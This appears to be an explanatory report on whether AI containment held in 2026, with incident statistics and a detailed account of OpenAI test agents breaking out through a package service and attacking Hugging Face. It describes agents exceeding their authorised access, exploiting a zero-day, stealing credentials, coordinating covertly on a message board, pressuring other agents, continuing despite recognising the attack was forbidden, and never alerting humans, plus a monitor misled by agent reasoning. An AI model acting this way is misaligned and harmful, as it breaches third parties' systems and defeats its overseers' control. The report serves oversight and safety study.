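# Is AI containment holding against more capable systems and faster attacks?

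## What containment means and what is being claimed

AI containment is the set of measures that limit an AI system to the resources and purposes its operators authorised. They matter most for agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a command line or a browser, and take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A person decides what to do with the text a chatbot without tools produces, but an agent can send an email or run code itself, so a mistake may take effect before anyone has reviewed it.

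The idea of containment is older than the AI systems that need it. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem", which is how to run a program without letting it leak data to outsiders. Writers on AI later discussed the "AI box", in which a machine cleverer than people is sealed off from the world except for a text link to a human guard. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in a 1993 essay that such a box would not hold, because a mind running far faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise advice that would set it free. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, tested the idea by playing the AI in a text chat, and the first two volunteers to play the guard both let him out. In these discussions the danger came from conversation. Companies later built agents that are useful because they connect to other systems,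 and the problems that followed were more mundane. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not know until a week later (Fortune, 2026). Disclosures of other escapes followed. An escape is any case in which an agent reaches a system outside its authorised environment, whether or not it broke a barrier to get there. Some escapes use a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about when it is exploited. Some use a misconfiguration, a barrier that people set up wrongly or left open, so the agent does not need to find a new flaw. Much of the argument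 about 2026 is about which of the two a given case involved.

### The layers

Companies build containment in layers because any one layer may fail. In a May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that an operator can supervise what an agent does or restrict what it is able to do. Anthropic uses "containment" only for the restrictions. People in the public debate use it for both, and this broader meaning is better for judging 2026 because complaints about poor supervision recur throughout the debate.

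The most basic restriction is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems. It is often a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) that the operator can delete afterwards. Network limits govern which outside addresses the sandbox can contact, if any. Agents that write software usually need to fetch other people's code, so engineers open a few approved routes, which an agent could also use to get out. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some of the failures that led Anthropic to revise its designs ran along permitted routes like these. Credentials and permissions, such as passwords, access keys, and the right to read a file but not change it, determine what the agent can open on the systems it reaches. Willison (2026), a software developer, highlighted Anthropic's reasoning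 on this point: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated" (smuggled out).

A barrier of this sort stops well-behaved and badly behaved agents alike, but only if it was built soundly.

Training and instructions work differently from outside controls. Developers train a model to refuse some requests and keep to its task, and at the start of a job they tell it in writing which systems it may touch. This is part of alignment, the effort to make a system reliably pursue what its developers intended. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* contrasts alignment with a second school that works on security and outside controls. Training can also teach the wrong behavior. A model that learns from scores may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. Written instructions,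 for their part, cannot physically stop a model from reaching a system. In some of the 2026 tests, the testers had told the models that they were inside a simulation while a real route to the internet was open. "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another," a manager at the security firm Forescout wrote of those cases in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*.

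Classifiers are automated filters, separate from the model, that block or flag dangerous requests or outputs. A developer can switch one off without altering the model, which matters in testing. Monitoring means recording what the agent does and having a person or another program review the record. The record may cover commands and network traffic, and often the chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces before and between its actions. Monitoring need not stop anything itself, but people rely on it to learn when something needs to be stopped. This summer, unusual network traffic revealed an agent's unauthorised activity at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, Scientific American reported.

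Human approval means the agent pauses before a risky step and waits for a yes. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an essay from 2025, describes its author's trial of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He often could not tell what a request was for, soon grew tired of the questions and gave blanket permission for many common commands. Shutdown is the power to halt an agent and cancel its access, and it has to reach every copy of the agent and every side process the agent has started. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an op-ed of 20 October 2026, describes a hypothetical shutdown that only looks complete. An operator suspends a military logistics system and the screen confirms the order, but a second agent working on its behalf keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

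Human oversight is people's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it and stop it in time. Response time is the interval from a harmful action to the moment it stops, and it includes detection, escalation, decision and shutdown. To show that all these layers are good enough, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

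### Why test agents get tools and lose safeguards

Companies testing a model's hacking ability give it a command line because they sell models with tools, and few customers intend to use a model without them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also ties the "critical" level for cybersecurity to what a "tool-augmented model" can do against well-defended systems without human intervention, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Testers have to give a model tools and see how far it gets against a practice target, because asking it questions won't show whether it meets that description.

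Testers switch off safeguards for the same reason. If the classifier stays on and the agent fails to break into the practice network, the tester cannot tell whether the model is weak or the classifier stopped it. The difference matters because classifiers can fail, and somebody may one day run the same model without them. So testers remove the classifier to find the model's upper limit. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, a September 2026 column in The New Indian Express, treats this as unavoidable in any measurement of raw capability. According to Digital Trends, AISI deliberately relaxed some protections and gave the models live internet access in tests it reported in August, but it never told them to target real people or organisations.

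As a result, dangerous-capability tests run some of the most capable models with fewer layers of protection than the public versions have. That reasoning applies to filters and refusals but not to monitoring, because watching an agent need not change its score. Yet OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

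### Who says what

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said most plainly that people are losing control. "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening," he told a conference in November 2026, in remarks that Hindustan Times published. He was describing more than a leak, since he said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, had expressed a similar view in late July, writing that efforts to align models were "not keeping pace with their development". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) He was answering readers who called the attack a marketing stunt or said that software without intentions is no cause for worry. He replied that companies are responsible for what their models do, even though they don't fully control them.

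On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", a higher number than it had made public. In a statement carried by KPBS, OpenAI did not dispute the number but called the problem "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Bonta mostly blamed the company's priorities rather than its models' capabilities, citing "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In December Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the weakness is in detection, because the ability to notice a loss of control has fallen behind what the models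 can do.

Others blame ordinary carelessness. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (4 August 2026), Aviv Nahum of the security firm Above Security called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, also a security company, said that when safety testing relies wholly on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Robert Costello of Merlin Group expected AI companies to be "setting the standard for designing systems that assume human error". Carelessness easily explains Anthropic's cases, where a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left its models connected to the internet, but it fits OpenAI's less well, since the article also says the agent found a zero-day in its sandbox.

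The middle position starts from that contrast. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, published around the beginning of August, calls the OpenAI and Anthropic cases "different classes of failure" but concludes from both that control should focus on what an agent can reach and with whose permission. The Forescout manager in TechRadar wrote that the July events "should not be viewed solely as a failure of artificial intelligence". The New Indian Express column rejects both the talk of machines going rogue and the reply that they only did what their training rewarded. It says a company ran such a swarm "in a vessel insufficient to contain it" because of the race for capital.

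The Eurasia Review op-ed warns about loose vocabulary. It treats an unauthorised action, a failed attempt to intervene and a system that no one can bring back under control as different levels of failure, and places the recent incidents on "the lower rungs of that ladder". The warning is fair, because people often use "loss of control" in different senses without saying which they mean. In September, a United Nations scientific panel reserved the phrase for situations in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a narrower term, "rogue deployment", for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

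Claims about faster attacks mostly concern criminals. Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) on 16 November, after its researchers found a criminal system that could turn newly published software fixes into attacks without a hacker directing each step. Google, which sells automated defences, also said that people cannot feasibly defend at human speed against threats at machine speed, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*. "Machine speed" loosely means that operations run faster, more continuously or more in parallel than human operators could manage. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, was more measured than the headline. He said attackers are "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", as reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews,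 2026).

Opinion on this point changed within the year. On 14 May, Axios (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models found that the models might still need "significant human expertise" to work well. By 10 August, Joshua Saxe, co-founder of a cybersecurity firm, was telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI had become "powerful enough to automate hacking" in the past six months. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*).

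### Four statements

The statement "Containment is failing and attacks are too fast for us" contains at least four claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Agents are crossing the barriers. This concerns events, and people can count events, provided they agree on what to count. They do not yet. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, put loss-of-control incidents at 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That makes well over 300 in a month, against California's 80-odd for OpenAI's testing.

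2. They cross them because models are more capable, and not only because people were careless. This concerns causes, and the two causes can combine: an open door matters only if something in the room is able to use it. The useful comparison is with a weaker model in the same badly built sandbox.

3. Harmful activity runs faster than people can respond. Two clocks are involved, one for the attack and one for the response time. An attack need not be quick in any absolute sense to win. One that lasts two days outruns a company that takes a week to notice.

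4. The gap is widening. This is a claim about a trend, in which safeguards and response times improve more slowly than the models do. It could be false even if the first three are true, if defenders are slowly catching up from a bad start.

A person can accept some of these statements and reject others, as most of the people quoted above seem to do. Nahum takes the first for granted and disputes the second. Bonta firmly asserts the first but attributes it to a company's culture, which leaves the second open. Verma's complaint about detection bears on the third and fourth, and it would stand even if every escape of 2026 had begun with a misconfiguration. Hultquist affirms the speed of attacks but plays down their novelty. Google's evidence comes from criminals running their own tools outside any AI company's sandbox, so the third statement could be true of them even if every test environment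 in the industry had held.

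## What would count as evidence either way

If agents really are crossing barriers, thorough searches of test logs should keep finding cases, in environments built by different teams. It would count against this claim if the searches found nothing, or if every case traced back to one or two faulty environments. The result also depends on what the searchers count. In July 2026, agents under test at AISI, the UK government's testing body, targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this was not a sandbox escape, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. The case would therefore be included in a count of unauthorised actions against outsiders but not in a count of broken barriers.

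Running a weak model and a strong one many times in the same badly built sandbox can show whether escapes depend on the models' capability or only on the engineers' carelessness. If capability matters, the strong model will escape more often, and strong models will also begin to escape from well-built environments. If only carelessness matters, the two models will escape about equally often, and the escapes will stop once somebody fixes the sandbox's flaws. AISI came close to this comparison by accident when it gave one hacking challenge to seven models in 122 runs (a run is one attempt by one model at one task). Its totals imply that agents took unsanctioned action in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

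That is a big difference, but models differ in how readily they try to escape as well as in what they can do. Anthropic later gave eight of its models simulated coding tasks that tempted them to cross the sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried in 59 per cent of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in none, and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, the highest rate. So newer models can be more capable but less prone to try, and a raw escape rate combines the effects of capability and willingness to try.

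To judge whether attacks are too fast for people to stop, an investigator needs to know when the harmful activity began, when it did its damage and when people stopped it. If attacks are too fast, the damage will usually be complete before people stop the activity, and if they aren't, the alarm will usually come in time to prevent some of the damage. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier.

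To tell whether the gap is widening, researchers would need to repeat the same measurement over several generations of models, with the same definition of an escape and the same search method. A single incident, however bad, is not enough. A widening gap would appear as more escapes per environment or as response times that fall further behind the attacks, and a closing gap would show the reverse. The searches companies made in the summer of 2026 could be the first measurement in such a series, but showing a trend would require later ones.

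### What a bare count leaves out

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's figure of 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day is alarming, but it is a count of reports, and nobody can estimate the risk from it without knowing how much agent activity it covers. Ten escapes would be a crisis if they came from a thousand runs, but might be bad luck with one supplier if they came from ten million.

An escape rate makes containment look better than it is if it includes runs in which the model refused to try, because those runs have almost no chance of ending in an escape. In an earlier study, AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 hacking exercises ten times each. One model refused to engage in at least 30 per cent of its attempts, mostly by repeating an apology through transcripts about 800 messages long. AISI was concerned that it could not judge the model's ability on tasks the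 model had never tried.

Incident counts can also obscure severity. AISI listed 19 unsanctioned actions in its July case but warned that they "were not separate incidents", since most belonged to one agent's sustained effort. The same events can therefore be counted as 1, 10 or 19. A simple count also gives the same weight to an agent that posts a message for other agents as to one that tries to slip malicious code into software that people use.

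The number of reported incidents also depends on who is looking for them. Anthropic began searching its logs on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge in late July and August, but the cases that Anthropic and AISI found occurred between January and July. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew of Anthropic's cases when they happened.

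Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (August 2026) reports that Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, said his team had similar breakouts in 2019. His co-founder was running a prototype agent on a home network when it found the control page of a sound card, looked up the default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it scan systems outside the house. Antani was speaking from memory at a trade conference. His firm builds agents of this kind, and he was critical of what he called the AI companies' "fear-mongering". His account doesn't show how common such cases were. But if an agent got out in 2019 and the public heard about it seven years later, the absence of earlier cases from the public record is poor evidence that there were none.

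The amount of testing has grown too. Anthropic started its hacking evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added more since, so even a constant escape rate would now produce more escapes. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies using AI agents, was right to caution that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". To tell whether escapes have become more frequent or are just being searched for more, a company would have to run the same search over its old and new transcripts and compare escape rates rather than totals.

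### A worked example: 3 in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is one of the few disclosures that give the number of runs reviewed as well as the number of incidents. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs.

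With only three incidents, chance could easily have made the number higher or lower. If incidents are rare and independent of one another, the number in a fixed set of runs follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly k incidents when λ are expected is λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!. The exact 95 per cent interval for λ is 0.62 to 8.77, because three or more incidents would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time if λ were 0.62, as would three or fewer if λ were 8.77. Dividing both values by 141,006 runs gives a range of about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs. Even if these assumptions hold, the top of the range is about 14 times the bottom.

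The calculation also divides incidents by runs, which are different units. According to Anthropic's post, the three incidents took place in six runs, because four runs of one evaluation involved attacks on the same company. Six runs in 141,006 is 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval of 1.6 to 9.3.

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million is 0.8 per 100 million, about 2,500 times lower than the July rate, even though Anthropic now knew of more incidents. The rate fell because the search covered many more transcripts, so the fall is not evidence that the models became safer. BTW Media, a technology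 news site, had already warned against using the earlier total of 141,006 runs as the base of a general failure rate, since the runs differ in model, benchmark, configuration and date. AISI's rate is much higher, at 10 runs in 122, or 8 per cent, because its runs come from one difficult challenge with the internet deliberately open.

Even if the search had found no escapes, it would not have ruled out the rate Anthropic reported, 2.1 per 100,000 runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no escapes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np reaches about 3. So after n runs with no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. This is known as the "rule of three", and for 141,006 runs it gives an upper limit of about 2.1 per 100,000.

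A clean record means very little when the sample is small. The five other models in AISI's test had about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of its runs still has about a 7 or 8 per cent chance of getting through nine without doing so. METR (2026) wrote at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller update. The strength of that evidence depends on how many runs were scanned. Finding no cases in 300 runs is compatible with a rate of 1 in 100, while finding none in 300,000 is compatible with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

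### Why the interval is too narrow

The Poisson interval assumes that the 141,006 runs are independent. But runs that share an environment also share its faults, so many runs in one environment provide less information than the same number spread across different environments.

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by a single outside partner, where the same kind of misconfiguration had left internet access open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent failures by models. If so, the incident rate would be better calculated per environment, or even per partner, but Anthropic's July post doesn't give the number of either.

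Suppose, as an invented example, that the 141,006 runs came from 1,000 environments, with about 141 runs in each. If runs in the same environment always succeed or fail together, the review contains only 1,000 independent observations. Three faulty environments would then mean a rate of 3 per 1,000, with an interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000. In practice, outcomes within an environment are only partly correlated. The standard correction in survey statistics is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike its members are. With m at 141 and ρ at only 0.1, the 141,006 runs are equivalent to about 9,400 independent ones, and the interval is nearly four times as wide as it would be if all the runs were independent.

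A rate per environment estimates how likely the next environment is to have a hole in it. To estimate how often an agent finds the hole, we would need a rate per run, and so would need to know how many times Anthropic ran the evaluation that produced four attacks on one company. Four attacks in four runs would mean that the model gets out whenever it can, while four in 400 would mean that it seldom does.

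Behaviour clusters, as faults do. Anthropic later replayed AISI's most serious case from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. From that point, the outcome depended largely on the model. One agent in AISI's runs also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them, so some of the ten runs are partly consequences of others.

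The same caution applies to good outcomes. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its most recent model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. But when the company replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions has an independent 5.5 per cent chance of including a stop, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If the stretches are closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

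Clustering widens the interval, and missed escapes make the whole estimate too low. If investigators notice only half of the escapes, the real rate is double the reported one. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, but there turned out to be at least four. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and the company had not managed to reach the third.

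The later search was far larger and found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But a search that misses half of all escapes would still catch four out of four about 6 per cent of the time, and the known cases may also be easier to spot. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. In a separate trial, one of its AI monitors missed the worst of the incidents because the agent's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic says it could not check all of its automated classifications by hand. This doesn't prove that there are more escapes to find, but the finding of "no other cases" is only as reliable as the search, and four known cases are too few to establish how reliable the search is.

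### Tests with safeguards off, and quiet periods

A deployed product can cause this sort of harm only if the model attempts something harmful, is able to carry it out, and gets past whatever filters and barriers are in place. A test with the classifiers off gives evidence about the first two conditions but not the third, so it can overstate the risk from the version customers use.

The objection that "the safeguards were off" is fair only if the missing safeguards would have worked on the behaviour in question. When Anthropic ran three of its production classifiers over the transcripts of its three July incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every transcript. Anthropic was testing its own classifiers on incidents it already knew about, but a single flag is enough to end a session, so the margin is wide. A different filter, designed to catch dangerous actions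 by agents doing ordinary programming work, would have blocked only 7 per cent of the actions in one of the three incidents.

The objection also doesn't excuse the test, because the organisations Claude broke into were real. These incidents are weak evidence about the safety of released products, but they are direct evidence about how well companies contain their own experiments, which is a large part of what people mean when they say containment is failing.

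A period without reported incidents is harder to interpret than an incident. If a company's agents escape three times a quarter on average and its monitoring has a 90 per cent chance of catching each escape, only about 7 per cent of quarters will pass without a report, so a quiet quarter is good evidence that no agent escaped. If the monitoring has a 10 per cent chance, about 74 per cent of quarters will be quiet, and a quiet quarter is almost no evidence of that. The traffic that alerted AISI in July was going through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, and only general security monitoring picked it up. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. An agent that took a less conspicuous route might have gone unnoticed, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

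### Questions to ask of a new incident report

1. What is the unit: an action, a run, an environment or a whole incident?
2. How many runs and how many separate environments did the investigators search, and in how many of them could an escape have happened?
3. Did the agent break a sound barrier, go through one that people had left open, or use access that the testers had granted?
4. What did it do once it was out, and to whom?
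5. Which safeguards were off, and is there evidence that they would have stopped this behaviour?
6. Who noticed, by what means, and would they have noticed a less conspicuous case?
7. When did the activity begin, when did someone notice and when did it stop? The date of the announcement answers none of these.
8. What did other models do in the same environment?
9. Is this a first account, and has anyone outside the company seen the logs?

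## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

The best-documented escape of 2026 began as a routine test of hacking ability at OpenAI. Over about six days in July, agents in that test reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's live systems and copied credentials, private data and source code. Three investigations of the case drew on different evidence. Hugging Face's timeline, published on 27 July, uses records from the machines under attack. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, uses evidence from its own network. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day as OpenAI's report, describes what the agents wrote to one another and in their chains of thought. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

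### The test and the package service

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to build an attack that exploits it. To prove that the attack works, the agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data on a separate target machine. Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products, as is usual in such tests. It had also left out the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer that its commercial agents have, which it now says would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable size.

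OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet, and their sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents' approved way to get other people's code was through OpenAI's own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches and stores software packages. This package service was connected to the internet, and agents in many sandboxes could reach it, many of them using the same login.

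### Two months of warnings

The agents had misused the package service before July. In the earliest case OpenAI has found, an agent wrote its own file to the service on 20 April. OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May, according to Willison's timeline, which is based on the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The next day, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent persisted and tried to make the package service fetch the files, but this failed and left a stray file behind.

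On 12 May another agent with a missing file deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. They could use the service as a message board without exploiting a software flaw, because the shared login already let them write to it.

By 26 May, partly by trading information on the board, agents had found a flaw that let them relay requests to the internet through the package service. Around this time, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board, as well as forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, other agents, whose tasks allowed limited web access, collected six logins that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed and used them to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July attack, but its agents were writing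 to Hugging Face's systems without permission more than six weeks before it.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to make themselves administrators of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert that something in the research network was probing for open connections. The responders traced the probing to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two days after the alert, agents were running their own code inside the service.

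The agents' own traffic ended this episode by overloading the service late on 4 July. During the repair on 5 July, engineers found accounts and programs that the agents had installed. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' logins and had a rebuilt copy running less than six hours after opening a security incident. They blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights and reported it to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but the information had not reached the people who decided on the restart.

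### From the restart to the break-in

The rebuilt service had other flaws. Wijk and colleagues later studied a group of the agents, and about three hours after the first agent in that group started work, an agent reached a public web page. The times below are OpenAI's, except those for the mass stoppage of 12 July and the lockout of 13 July. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the stoppage from the agents' transcripts.

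| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach a page on the public internet |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board on the rebuilt package service |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code on a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and later use it as a base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face logins, which it found in a public dataset |
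| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious data file makes a live Hugging Face server disclose internal settings |
| 11 July, 05:04 | Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems appear on the board |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 12 July, 17:28 | Agents copy a 731-megabyte private benchmark file into OpenAI's environment |
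| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download Hugging Face source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

One of OpenAI's barriers worked at first. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The agent then got around them by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in the package service.

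At Hugging Face, the agents reached 41 of the production workers that process datasets for users. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to a private repository, which triggered an automatic test that ran their code, but nobody merged the change and it never reached a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

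Counts of the agents' actions show a similar pace. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. The count starts two days before the first leak from Hugging Face's servers because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere.

Nobody has explained the stoppage of 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had mentioned running out of budget. All eleven agents they identified as the main coordinators were gone by then. So the attack had largely wound down, apparently by accident, by the time Hugging Face closed it off. The remaining agents still took the source code almost a day after the stoppage.

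### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, without naming an owner. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

It got its answer only because agents attacked OpenAI as well. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that the package service uses to sign its administrators' credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found that key, and code for using it, left on the service, and made themselves administrators again. They then took control of a group of servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day about odd activity on accounts connected with the package service, and by the evening staff were shutting down the ExploitGym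 runs.

While cleaning up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in at its own systems, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July.

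Stuart Russell said that the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's infrastructure, probably referring to the events of 19 July. OpenAI's account supports the narrower claim that the agents controlled the package service and a group of servers in its research environment. OpenAI says that customer data and products were unaffected, but responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and to close 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

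### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these runs. About 1,200 of them, fewer than one in ten, found the main message board. They posted over 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

It was unusual for an agent to find the board, but those that did nearly always joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, some only briefly. These 700 runs are clustered, like Anthropic's, because the agents ran on two models, read the same messages and used the same stolen credentials. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face calls the intruder "the agent", in the singular. The size of the group matters mainly because it affected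 how much the agents could get done.

The agents divided the work. One agent, which had a large budget and the same task as the agent that founded the board, took over the founder's notes and began giving out assignments. It issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point done work that traced back to it. The agents also set up personal mailboxes, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent posted under another's name by mistake. They made rules for holding or vetoing risky steps, but these did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

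Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't learn on its own how the scorer handled that answer. A group can learn this if one member submits early and arranges for the others to see what happens. Coordinators recruited agents with little budget left for these experiments, and sometimes pressed them hard. One coordinator told a hesitant recruit that it had nothing left to lose and that the result "saves hundreds". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group achieved several results that no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

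The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Scruples occasionally changed their behaviour. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked machine, and a third vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning deception aimed at a person. These were exceptions, and a more typical agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

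No agent warned a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to report anything and did not look for one. These findings call for some caution, because the investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts and left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a warning to a human is distinctive, so searching for one is less likely to go wrong than judging motives.

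### Why it happened

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among them. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that had been solved.

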